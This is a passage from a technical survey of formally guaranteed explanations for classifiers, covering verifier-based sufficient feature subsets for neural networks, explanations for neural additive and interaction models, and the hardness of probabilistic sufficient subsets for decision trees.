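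Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve small public datasets with 9 to 32 features. Finding an irreducible subset took less than a second on average. Finding a smallest subset took longer, and with a limit of half an hour per dataset, they finished on nine of the twelve. On those nine, irreducible subsets kept about 58% of the features and smallest ones about 53%. For the hepatitis data, finding a smallest subset removed two more of the 19 features but raised the average time from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds. They thought the advantage questionable given the extra time.

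Images were much harder. Networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons were trained to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in images of 784 pixels. Finding an irreducible subset took 53 seconds on average, and the subset kept 64% of the pixels, or about 500. No run found a smallest subset within an hour.

The results depended on the deletion order. When the program tried pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, which reveals little about why the network classified the image as a 3. Trying the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark ones first, gave different subsets, but all were correct and irreducible.

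### Making the whole-domain check cheaper

Ignatiev and colleagues' guarantee covers every possible value of the omitted features. Two papers from early 2026 keep that guarantee and try to make the problem easier for the solver.

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first try to settle each check without the solver by passing ranges through the network instead of single values. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The scores of the two classes are a + b and a − b. For the input (0.7, 0.2), they are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

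If x₂ is free, a lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and b between 0.2 and 0.5. The first score is therefore at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, which proves that x₂ can be left out. If x₁ is free instead, the ranges of the two scores overlap, so the method can't determine whether x₁ can be left out. The scores do tie when x₁ is 0.2 or less, because b is then zero, but the program has to run the solver to establish this.

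Range propagation is sound, meaning it never certifies an insufficient subset, but incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to certify a sufficient one. It treats a and b as if they could take their extreme values at the same time. In the first case it proves a lead of only 0.1, while the true smallest lead is 0.4. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

Even a failed attempt can leave the solver with fewer switches to consider, because a neuron whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative has only one possible switch setting. In Gomes and colleagues' tests, this removed about half to two thirds of the switches in most networks.

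The new method helped more on the larger network. For 20 digit images and a network of six layers with eight neurons each, it cut the total time from 9,171 seconds to 2,513 (from about 7.6 minutes per image to 2.1). With four such layers, it was slower than the old method, taking 2,444 seconds instead of 1,456. In the larger test, the solver used only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds, so nearly all the remaining time must have gone on computing ranges and rewriting constraints, which a more efficient program could probably do faster. Both methods return the same irreducible subsets, but Gomes and colleagues do not report their sizes.

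*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts the input domain into pieces by splitting a feature's range in half, then checks each piece separately. A subset is sufficient exactly when it passes in every piece, so a counterexample in any piece shows that it is insufficient. Splitting again helps because it can leave fewer neurons that switch between on and off. For example, a neuron that computes −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, can be on or off. In the half where x₂ is at least 0.35, the value never goes below zero, so the neuron is linear there.

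Queiroz and colleagues split at most three features, which makes eight pieces. They used datasets with 9 to 25 features and networks with 16 neurons per layer. On credit data with 14 features, splitting cut the total time for a network with four hidden layers from 6,156 seconds to 3,867. On heart disease data it saved 40%. On two other datasets, splitting into eight pieces made the four-layer network slower to explain, and splitting never helped with two hidden layers. They picked the features at random, so a better choice might save more time.

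Without slicing, the basic method slows down quickly as layers are added. Explaining the same credit decisions took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. The four-layer network has 32 more neurons than the two-layer one and took nearly 200 times as long.

### Small changes only

The other response is to prove a weaker guarantee. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses the bounded definition of sufficiency described earlier, in which each omitted pixel can differ from its original brightness by at most a set amount ε. This keeps more neurons on one side of zero, which makes the queries easier, and it allows the use of verifiers written specially for neural networks. The search is still the deletion algorithm, with one query per pixel.

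With ε at 5% of the brightness range, explanations of handwritten digits had 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to compute. For 32-by-32-pixel photographs of traffic signs, with ε ten times smaller, explanations had 357 pixels and took 14 minutes. Many of the pixels kept for the digits were black background pixels, because making them paler might turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3. A pertinent positive cannot contain such pixels, because black is its "off" value.

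When a query fails, the verifier produces an input that the network classifies differently, and Wu and colleagues return these inputs with the explanation as evidence for each pixel kept. The method also works for networks that output a number. They applied it to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and required the estimate to stay within a set distance of the original.

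Wu and colleagues measure how much blanking or inverting each pixel alone changes the class score, and try the least sensitive pixels first. On digits, this order gave 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. On the first ten test images, it nearly always beat all of 100 random orders. But it ranks features one at a time, so it can go wrong in the way described above. On the four-feature network, it would free feature 1 first and return three features where one is enough.

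The results also depend on the verifier. When Wu and colleagues repeated the digit test with a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete, the explanations grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell from 175 seconds to 106. On traffic signs, the explanations grew only from 357 pixels to 385 and the time stayed the same, because ε was so small that the fast verifier could settle most questions.

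*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. It tries to free half of the remaining features with one query, and if the query fails, it splits that half again. This gives the same result as checking the features one at a time in the same order, but with fewer queries. A variant checks both halves more thoroughly, which can give smaller subsets but takes longer.

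A third way to save time is to shrink the network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues build a much smaller network whose behaviour encloses the original's, so any subset sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the large one. They first look for an explanation in the small network, which is less precise and may need more features. They then enlarge the network step by step, removing features as they go. A user can stop at any stage and still have a sufficient subset. They report smaller explanations and shorter times than earlier verifier-based methods, though their explanations still took nearly three hours per traffic sign.

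### Freeing many features at once

The most recent step brings back the budget from the linear case. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use a verification technique that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of the input. For each rival class i, and for every input x′ in a chosen region, it gives

(score of class i) − (score of the predicted class) ≤ wᵢ · x′ + bᵢ.

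The right-hand side is additive. At the instance itself it should be negative, say −mᵢ, where mᵢ acts as a margin. Each freed feature can raise the right-hand side by at most a fixed amount, so if these amounts add up to no more than mᵢ for every rival, no rival can overtake. One can therefore free hundreds of features with a single calculation instead of testing them one by one.

With two classes, sorting the features gives the largest set that the bound allows to be freed. With more classes, finding that set is NP-hard, as it is for linear classifiers, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It ranks features by the largest share of any margin that each would use up, and frees them in order, starting with the smallest. Suppose the margins against two rival classes are 10 and 20. Feature A would use up 2 of the first and 8 of the second, feature B 7 and 4, and feature C 3 and 3. Their largest shares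 are 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.3 for C. The rule frees C, then A, and then stops, because freeing B would bring the total for the first margin to 12, above its limit of 10. In the tests, the greedy rule was about ten times faster than an exact solver in a single round, and its subsets were at most about nine features larger.

The method depends on tight linear bounds, which loosen as the region grows. If the region lets every pixel vary at once, the bound may already be positive at the original input, and the method can't free anything. FAME therefore computes the bound for inputs in which at most m features differ from the instance, whichever features those are. This bound is valid for any set of up to m freed features, so the candidates need not be chosen beforehand. The program tries each possible value of m and keeps the largest set it frees. It then recomputes the bounds with that set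 free and at most m others changing, and repeats until it frees no more features.

FAME largely does without a deletion order. The program chooses the earlier features by costs that it recalculates in each round. An order affects only the last few features, which a final stage tests individually.

The table compares FAME with VeriX+ on four small image classifiers. The fully connected networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The convolutional networks start with layers that combine only small patches of the image, followed by a layer of 20 neurons. The omitted pixels could vary by 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

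| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME alone usually found smaller subsets than VeriX+, even though only VeriX+ guarantees irreducibility. This is possible because irreducible subsets vary in size, and the one VeriX+ finds depends on its feature order. Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME's subsets are consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected network for traffic signs. On that network, a single round of FAME kept only 243 features, fewer than repeated rounds did, although repeating should improve the result. Boumazouza and colleagues don't comment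 on this.

### How far from irreducible

A subset from FAME is certainly sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features that were kept only because the bounds are loose. Boumazouza and colleagues bound the number of these features. They free each kept feature separately, together with all the features that are already free, and run an attack, which is a quick search for an input that changes the class. If the attack succeeds, the feature has to stay. All such features can be settled at the same time, because freeing more features later can't make a counterexample disappear. Only the features on which the attack fails might be unnecessary, so counting them gives an upper limit on the number of unnecessary features.

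For the fully connected network on digits, the attack left 44 of 225 features undecided. VeriX+ then checked those with an exact verifier and removed fewer than one on average. For the convolutional network on digits, the attack left 104 of 122 undecided, and VeriX+ removed about nine. For the convolutional network on signs, the attack left 220 of 322 undecided, and VeriX+ removed none. So the undecided count is a loose limit on how many features can be removed, but the subsets seem to have been close to irreducible, unless the exact verifier ran out of time on some features.

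The excess is measured against an irreducible subset inside the one FAME found. A much smaller sufficient subset may exist elsewhere, and the procedure does not bound how much smaller it could be.

The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues tested, ResNet-2B, has five convolutional layers and a few thousand neurons. It sorts small colour photographs into ten classes and had been trained to resist small changes, which makes verification easier. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, taking 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, with each colour value allowed to vary by 2/255. The complete procedure is reported to free 241 pixels, which seems inconsistent with 476 because the later stages can only free more. The two averages may cover different sets of images. With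 either figure, the explanation contains more than half of the image.

### What the guarantees cost

The faster methods give a guarantee only for small changes to the input, and the explanation depends heavily on ε, the limit on the size of those changes. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that when ε was 1%, every pixel was irrelevant and the explanation was empty. They suggest showing users how the explanation changes with ε and letting them choose.

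Whole-domain guarantees don't require choosing ε, but the experiments described here have achieved them only for networks with fewer than a hundred neurons.

Methods for deep networks mostly guarantee that a subset is irreducible, but not that it is the smallest. Wu and colleagues say that methods for finding a smallest subset are often too slow to finish on large models and images, and they rely on the sensitivity order to get near one. An irreducible subset is also unlikely to be unique. Changing only one pixel by 5% will rarely alter a network's answer. If no single pixel can alter it but several together can, the uniqueness test fails, and an image probably has a great many irreducible subsets.

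Time limits weaken the guarantee further. Wu and colleagues allow each query 300 seconds. If the verifier hasn't finished by then, the feature can safely be kept, so the subset remains sufficient but may no longer be irreducible. When the verifier shows that a feature has to stay, it returns a counterexample, so a user can distinguish these features from those kept because of a timeout. The number of features kept without a counterexample is an upper bound on how many are unnecessary, as with FAME's undecided features.

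### Language models

None of the experiments above involved a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Part of the reason is size, since a transformer may have billions of parameters and ResNet-2B is already too large for exact methods. Another reason is that the standard encoding doesn't apply. It relies on a ReLU network becoming linear once every switch is set, but a transformer's attention layers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, so no choice of switches makes them linear.

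According to Wu and colleagues, La Malfa and others used hitting sets to compute smallest explanations for sentiment classifiers in 2021. If the words in an explanation stay fixed, the classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change when other words are replaced with any of their k closest neighbours in the model's representation of meaning. The set of possible replacements is finite, which helps the solver, but the guarantee doesn't cover arbitrary rewriting of the rest of the sentence.

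### Networks that explain themselves

The self-explaining networks of Bassan, Eliav and Gur output a subset of features along with each prediction, which moves the effort from explanation to training. During training, the network runs first on the full input and then on an input that keeps only the selected features. Training penalises the network for giving a different class on the second run and for selecting many features. The other features can take a fixed baseline value, random values, or values an attack has chosen to do the most damage within a small region.

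After training, generating an explanation takes no more compute than a prediction, so the approach is practical for models far too large for a verifier, including language models. But the training penalty only discourages subsets that are insufficient or not minimal, so it guarantees neither property. Training against an attack makes insufficient subsets rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the attack may miss a completion that changes the prediction.

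If the network is small enough to verify, the two approaches work well together. Checking a proposed subset takes one query. If the check succeeds, the deletion algorithm can start from that subset and needs one more query for each feature in it, whereas plain deletion needs 784 queries for a digit image.

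## Neural networks with additive structure

A neural network built as a sum can be explained without searching exponentially many feature subsets, which is one of the two obstacles to explaining general networks. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature i its own small network, gᵢ, and added the outputs and a constant to get a score. The networks train together, and the class is positive when the score is at least 0. Plotting each gᵢ as a curve gives an exact description of the model. A user can also remove a feature by deleting its curve, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest doing with race in a model that predicts reoffending.

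Because the score is additive, sorting the features by worst-case loss still gives a smallest subset, as it does for linear classifiers, provided that any limit on how far the features can move applies to each one separately. The losses are hard to find because a ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function, which can be lowest at any breakpoint, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

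In the worst case, finding the lowest output of a network with one input is as hard as finding it for a network with many yes/no inputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues show this by constructing a network whose early layers extract the binary digits of its single input, so that later layers can treat each digit as a separate feature.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that how much this matters depends on the features and the curves. If every feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all. If each gᵢ is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, calculus gives its lowest point. In both cases, finding a smallest subset takes polynomial time. If each gᵢ is a neural network and the features are continuous, the problem is coNP-hard, but it can be solved with a polynomial number of NP queries, which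 is not believed to be possible for general networks. A bank could therefore make its model much easier to explain by sorting incomes into twenty bands before training, but the model would then treat all incomes within a band alike.

### Ordering features without knowing their exact losses

Sorting requires only enough precision to tell which of two losses is larger. Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to narrow down each loss until the order is clear. For a positive instance, the steps are:

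1. For each feature, compute quick lower and upper bounds on the lowest value of gᵢ over the allowed range. Subtracting them from gᵢ(xᵢ) gives an interval that contains the loss.
2. Ask the verifier whether gᵢ stays above the midpoint of its bounds everywhere in the range. The answer rules out half of the interval.
3. Repeat step 2 until no two features' intervals overlap, then sort the features by loss.
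4. Use binary search to find how many features can be freed, starting from the smallest loss. Each test takes one query to the whole model.

Binary search works because sufficiency is monotone: if freeing the five cheapest features can change the decision, so can freeing the six cheapest.

Suppose the margin is 1, and the losses lie between 0.1 and 0.5 for feature A, between 0.4 and 1.2 for B, and between 1.5 and 2 for C. The intervals for A and B overlap, but if the verifier shows that B's loss is at least 0.8, the order is A, B, C. Freeing A is safe. Freeing A and B together gives a total loss between 0.9 and 1.7, which may exceed the margin, so the verifier has to check the whole model with both free. If it finds a counterexample, {B, C} is a smallest subset.

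For 23 features, the binary search takes about five queries to the whole model, whereas deletion takes 23. The narrowing takes more queries, but each is to a network with a single input, and a computer can process the features in parallel. Each feature needs about log₂(w/ξ) of these queries, where w is the width of its first interval and ξ is the gap between its loss and the nearest other loss. Bassan and colleagues call the total logarithmic, which assumes one processor per feature, because the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features.

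Near-ties need more narrowing steps, because ξ is tiny. Even with an exact tie the narrowing ends, because the weights have limited precision and so the lowest values do too. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most proportional to the length of the model's description. In their trained models, the smallest gap was around 10⁻⁸, and narrowing an interval of width 1 to that size takes about 27 halvings. When they deliberately made two networks almost identical, each tenfold reduction in the gap added about five seconds. Three queries per feature were often enough, partly because a counterexample from the verifier also tightens the bounds. The guarantee depends on the verifier, which has numerical tolerances and a time limit.

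### Tests on three datasets

Bassan and colleagues used 160 neurons per feature. Omitted features could vary by 0.5 on a normalised scale, or by 0.01 for the breast cancer data. The table compares the new method with deletion in a fixed order and with deletion that tries the least sensitive features first. Each cell gives the average number of features kept and the average time.

| Method | Breast cancer (30 features) | Credit (20) | HELOC home loans (23) |
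|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subset | 4.00 in 36 s | 3.76 in 133 s | 5.59 in 318 s |
| Deletion, fixed order | 16.58 in 635 s | 12.42 in 474 s | 15.60 in 146 s |
| Deletion, least sensitive first | 16.27 in 637 s | 3.82 in 408 s | 9.45 in 250 s |

The new method kept about a quarter to a third as many features as deletion in a fixed order. A good order can close most of that gap. On the credit data, deletion came within 0.06 features of the optimum when it tried the least sensitive features first. The breast cancer comparison is less reliable because each run had a limit of 600 seconds and deletion's average times exceed it. Deletion probably stopped before many of its subsets were irreducible.

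On HELOC, the new method was the slowest of the three. It must sort the features before it can free any, whereas deletion starts at once. Explanation size also depends on the radius. Reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the average HELOC explanation from 5.59 features to 2.77.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced sample points. This took only five to seven seconds and gave smaller subsets, averaging 2.67 features on the credit data and 3.04 on HELOC. But the verifier confirmed only 31% of the credit subsets and 25% of the HELOC subsets as sufficient. Some failures may come from narrow dips between sample points. Others probably come from the checks on the whole model, where 1,000 points can't cover the combinations of many free features. Adding up the lowest sampled value of each curve would avoid the second problem with almost no extra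 computation, though it still wouldn't be a proof.

### Letting features interact

Thresholding an additive score can't determine whether two yes/no features are equal. The scores of (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those of (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the equal pairs can't both be above the threshold while the unequal pairs are below it. Refaeli and colleagues, in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, therefore study networks whose components may depend on several features at once. The score is a constant plus a sum of components f_T(x_T), one for each set T in a chosen list of feature sets. The order of the model is the size of the largest set, so an ordinary neural additive model has order 1, and a model with a component for age and income together has order at least 2.

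They state that for some fixed order, finding a smallest sufficient subset is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for general networks. Their proof has a gap because it encodes logical formulas in which every rule has at most a fixed number of conditions, yet one rule must mention every variable. Such a formula can have at most a fixed number of variables, which makes the problem easy. The theorem is still true, and a direct argument proves it for order 3.

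Suppose each rule in a collection has three conditions on k choice variables and some response variables. Deciding whether some setting of the choice variables makes at least one rule apply, whatever the response variables are, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The construction replaces each choice variable aᵢ with two yes/no features, pᵢ for "aᵢ is true" and qᵢ for "aᵢ is false", and sets both to 1 in the instance. Each rule becomes a component that adds 1 to the score if the rule applies. For each i, another component subtracts a large penalty if pᵢ and qᵢ are both 0. The class is positive if the total is at least ½. One extra component adds 1 when p₁ and q₁ are both 1, which makes the instance positive.

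A sufficient subset of k features must contain pᵢ or qᵢ for every i, because otherwise both could be 0 and trigger the penalty. It therefore contains exactly one feature from each pair and no response variable. If it contains pᵢ, then qᵢ can be 0, which amounts to setting aᵢ to true. A subset of this form is sufficient exactly when, for every response, at least one rule applies under the resulting assignment.

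The problem is hard even when each component uses only two features. For yes/no values, the product xyz equals the minimum of xy + wz − 2xw − 2yw + 3w over w = 0 and w = 1, so adding one feature w per rule lets pairwise components replace each three-way component. When each component uses only one feature and all features are yes/no, the problem can be solved by sorting.

### Strong sufficiency

Demanding a stronger guarantee can make the problem tractable again. A subset is strongly sufficient if the class stays the same even when an omitted feature takes different values in different components. Real completions are the special case where those values agree, so every strongly sufficient subset is also sufficient. Adding up the worst reachable leaf of each tree in a forest uses the same idea.

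Refaeli and colleagues illustrate the difference with three yes/no features, the instance (1, 0, 1), and a score that is the sum of two components, f₁₂ and f₂₃, which share feature 2. Suppose features 1 and 3 stay fixed and feature 2 is free.

| Value of feature 2 | f₁₂ | f₂₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 1 either way, so {1, 3} is sufficient. But if feature 2 is 0 in f₁₂ and 1 in f₂₃, the total is −4, so {1, 3} is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient subset must therefore contain feature 2, although changing that feature alone has no effect on the score.

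This is less precise but simpler, because each component now has its own worst case and the worst cases add up. The loss from freeing a feature depends on which of its partners are free, so the features can't just be sorted. Instead, the method bounds the loss of each component for every combination of its features that might be free. For a pair, that means either feature alone or both. A 0–1 integer program then chooses the fewest features to keep while holding the total loss within the margin.

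The method solves this program twice because the verifier gives only bounds on the losses. Solving with the upper bounds gives a subset that is guaranteed to be sufficient, and solving with the lower bounds gives a minimum size for any strongly sufficient subset. If the two sizes match, the subset is a smallest strongly sufficient one. If not, the method halves the intervals and tries again. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model, but each round requires solving NP-hard problems. The same stopping rule would help an ordinary neural additive model with near-ties, since the order of two features matters only if it affects the size of the subset.

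### Small connected groups

The ordinary definition of sufficiency can be kept if the model's components share no features. A model can be put into this form by linking any two features that share a component, then merging all the components in each connected group into one function. No feature can then take conflicting values in different components, so strong and ordinary sufficiency are the same, and the integer program finds a smallest sufficient subset for the original model. In the three-feature example, all the features form one group. The merged function doesn't change when feature 2 does, so the method can leave feature 2 out.

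The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, because the program needs a loss for every combination of free features in that group. Groups can be large even when there are few interactions, since a chain of pairs such as {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and so on connects all the features into one group.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues let omitted features vary by 0.1 and compared their methods with the same two kinds of deletion. They tested strong sufficiency on models with a component for every feature and every pair of features. Each table cell gives the average share of features kept and the average time.

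| Dataset (features) | Accuracy | Strong sufficiency | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14) | 86.4% | 25.7% in 63 s | 45.2% in 2,200 s | 52.8% in 2,267 s |
| Bike Sharing (12) | 92.3% | 33.5% in 61 s | 36.3% in 1,137 s | 44.5% in 2,666 s |
| Breast Cancer (30) | 98.2% | 4.0% in 127 s | 3.5% in 3,082 s | 2.7% in 3,099 s |
| California Housing (8) | 88.9% | 19.7% in 72 s | 16.7% in 19 s | 16.0% in 18 s |
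| COMPAS (13) | 67.4% | 50.6% in 26 s | 50.3% in 2,805 s | 39.9% in 1,806 s |
| Diabetes (8) | 72.7% | 10.2% in 38 s | 11.1% in 169 s | 9.8% in 142 s |
| German Credit (20) | 72.5% | 64.9% in 137 s | 77.7% in 3,550 s | 73.9% in 3,570 s |
| Heart Disease (13) | 85.2% | 29.1% in 131 s | 27.1% in 2,766 s | 34.2% in 3,369 s |
| HELOC (22) | 72.5% | 38.4% in 910 s | 72.0% in 3,596 s | 77.5% in 3,600 s |

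Strong sufficiency was faster on every dataset except California Housing. On four datasets, its subsets were smaller than those from both kinds of deletion, but on Breast Cancer, California Housing and COMPAS they were larger than both. On COMPAS, it kept 6.6 of the 13 features on average, while deletion with the least sensitive features first kept 5.2. The smaller subsets on German Credit and HELOC are weak evidence, because deletion rarely finished on those two datasets. On German Credit, deletion in a fixed order ran out of time on 196 of 200 inputs.

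An exhaustive search finished on every input for two datasets with eight features. The subsets it found averaged 0.62 features on Diabetes and 1.26 on California Housing. Strong sufficiency raised these averages to 0.82 and 1.57, making the subsets roughly a quarter to a third larger. A hitting-set method that should also be exact averaged 1.17 on California Housing, so the exhaustive search must have missed the optimum on some inputs, perhaps because its verifier is sound but incomplete.

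The next table gives the results for sparse models, which have small connected groups.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Smallest subset | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.5% | 19.5% in 867 s | 25.7% in 1,070 s | 23.7% in 1,090 s |
| Bike Sharing | 91.6% | 23.5% in 243 s | 29.1% in 582 s | 32.7% in 2,216 s |
| Breast Cancer | 98.2% | 1.6% in 46 s | 2.4% in 172 s | 1.7% in 166 s |
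| California Housing | 87.8% | 15.7% in 50 s | 16.9% in 10 s | 15.8% in 10 s |
| COMPAS | 68.0% | 19.7% in 40 s | 31.5% in 1,334 s | 23.7% in 168 s |
| Diabetes | 72.7% | 8.8% in 69 s | 11.6% in 79 s | 9.7% in 59 s |
| German Credit | 72.5% | 31.3% in 216 s | 66.3% in 3,064 s | 54.8% in 1,620 s |
| Heart Disease | 85.2% | 18.9% in 183 s | 24.5% in 921 s | 24.9% in 1,445 s |
| HELOC | 74.1% | 21.1% in 710 s | 55.2% in 2,991 s | 62.3% in 3,216 s |

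The new method's subsets were the smallest on every dataset, as the theorem implies. The advantage was large on German Credit and HELOC but negligible on California Housing and Breast Cancer, where deleting features in a good order already gave subsets close to the smallest possible size. Restricting the interactions reduced accuracy only slightly, and the sparse models were at least as accurate as the models with all pairwise interactions on seven of the nine datasets.

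For one patient predicted not to have heart disease, the strongly sufficient subset had five features, including chest-pain type and resting ECG, while deleting the least sensitive features first left eight. Refaeli and colleagues say this certifies that no explanation with four or fewer features exists. But the model included all feature pairs, so the proof covers only strongly sufficient subsets, and a smaller ordinary sufficient subset may exist.

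### What the additive form gives up

On some tasks, a purely additive network predicts almost as well as an unrestricted one. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the additive network scored 0.830 at predicting deaths in intensive care, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.832 for an unrestricted network and 0.791 for logistic regression. On California house prices, its typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's but well below linear regression's.

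Adding interactions recovers part of the difference in accuracy. On a yes/no version of the housing task, the accuracy of Refaeli and colleagues' models rose from 86.2% with order 1 to 88.9% with all pairs. On COMPAS it rose from 66.5% to 67.4% with all pairs and 68.0% with sparse interactions, and on Heart Disease it didn't change. Explanations on Heart Disease took an average of about one second with order 1, over two minutes with all pairs, and over three minutes with sparse interactions.

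Higher orders soon become impractical. On Bike Sharing, sparse models of order 2, 3 and 4 were 91.6%, 91.8% and 93.0% accurate. The average explanation time rose from four minutes at order 2 to fifteen at order 3, and at order 4 the method explained only 32% of the inputs within an hour.

A guarantee over the whole range of the data, called strong sufficiency, is also possible, but it makes the explanations longer. On Heart Disease, explanations with this guarantee were still found for 60 of 61 patients, but they kept 61.2% of the features instead of 29.1%. Deletion kept 53.5% on the patients for whom it could finish.

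Someone who already has an unrestricted network can train an additive one to replace it. Refaeli and colleagues did this on two datasets by detecting the network's strongest interactions and building a sparse model from those alone. The connected groups had at most four features, and the method explained every test input. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes (four fewer patients classified correctly) and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease (two fewer). The explanations are exact for the new model but are not guaranteed to hold for the original network.

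These datasets are all tables with at most 30 columns, and each column is meaningful on its own. Agarwal and colleagues left images and language for future work. In an additive model of raw pixels, each pixel's contribution would not depend on the pixels around it, so the model could not recognise a shape that appears in different places.

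## Subsets that suffice with high probability

Even a smallest sufficient subset can be too long to read. For example, telling a 3 from an 8 takes 253 pixels on average. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* gives the limit for human decision makers as seven features, plus or minus two, and exact subsets often exceed it. A few rare completions can force many extra features into a subset, so one remedy is to tolerate a few completions that change the class.

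For a number δ between 0 and 1, a set S of features is δ-sufficient for the instance x if a random completion z keeps the class with probability at least δ:

Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S] ≥ δ.

Researchers call the probability on the left the precision of S. If every allowed input has positive probability, setting δ = 1 gives the exact definition.

The earlier loan tree approves anyone with a guarantor and anyone with both a job and savings. Suppose an applicant has all three, and each omitted answer is equally likely to be yes or no. With only the job fixed, half of the completions have a guarantor, and half of the rest have savings, so {job} has a precision of 3/4. The empty set has a precision of 5/8. At δ = 0.75, the job alone is an acceptable explanation, although it does not guarantee approval.

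### The distribution matters

These numbers depend on the assumption that yes and no are equally likely. If only 10% of applicants have a guarantor and 10% have savings, independently, the precision of {job} falls from 75% to 19%. If 90% have a guarantor, the empty set has a precision above 90%.

Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, as Arenas and colleagues do in their 2022 paper on trees, because precision can then be computed by counting completions. Taking the distribution from a dataset instead captures dependencies between features. But few rows may match a large subset, and if the only match is the instance itself, the measured precision is 100% because there are no other rows to check.

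### Fixing a feature can lower the precision

Unlike exact sufficiency, precision is not monotone. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a tree over three binary features gives the positive class unless exactly two features are 1, and the instance is (1, 1, 1).

| Features kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| any one | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

At δ = 0.6, the deletion algorithm starts with all three features and can't remove any of them, since removing any one lowers the precision to 1/2. It returns the full set every time, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

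*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls a δ-sufficient set locally minimal if removing any single feature takes it below δ. Irreducibility is stronger, since it requires that no proper subset be δ-sufficient. The paper's algorithm tests each feature once, and in general a single pass does not guarantee even local minimality. Suppose a model gives class 1 when x₃ = 1 and (x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0). For the instance (1, 1, 1) with δ = 0.7, testing the features in order keeps feature 1, because {2, 3} has a precision of 1/2. It then drops feature 2 and keeps feature 3. The result is {1, 3}, but {3} has a precision of 3/4, so a second pass would drop feature 1.

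Such failures seem rare in practice. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, cite earlier tests on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were irreducible.

### How hard the search becomes

For a single tree with yes/no features, it is easy to compute the precision of a given set but difficult to choose the set. Each leaf that the kept features don't rule out receives a fraction 1/2^k of the completions, where k is the number of omitted features on its path. The precision is the sum of these fractions over the leaves of the right class.

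Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient subset for every tree, for any fixed δ. Finding an irreducible one is also hard, which is more surprising because the exact version takes polynomial time. Their proof of this second result turns a logical formula into a tree in which the precision of a set equals the average share of the formula's clauses that a random completion satisfies. Deciding whether some variables can be unfixed without lowering that average is NP-hard, even with two variables per clause. The second result treats δ as part of the input, so it leaves open whether irreducible subsets are hard to find at a fixed threshold, such as 0.95.

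Settling for an approximate size doesn't help in general. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish trees with a (1 − ε)-sufficient subset of at most nᵋ features from trees with no ε-sufficient subset smaller than n − nᵋ. With ε = ¼ and 10,000 features, the algorithm would have to tell apart a tree in which ten features give 75% precision from one in which even 25% precision takes at least 9,990. (The theorem concerns growth with n, so these figures only illustrate the size of the gap.)

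The gap comes from padding. Kozachinskiy starts with a tree T for which it is hard to tell whether any choice of features, when fixed to 1, makes acceptance very likely. He adds a much larger block of new features, and the new classifier accepts an input if T does or if every new feature is 1. The all-ones instance has a short explanation if such a choice of features exists in T, and otherwise every explanation has to fix nearly the whole block.

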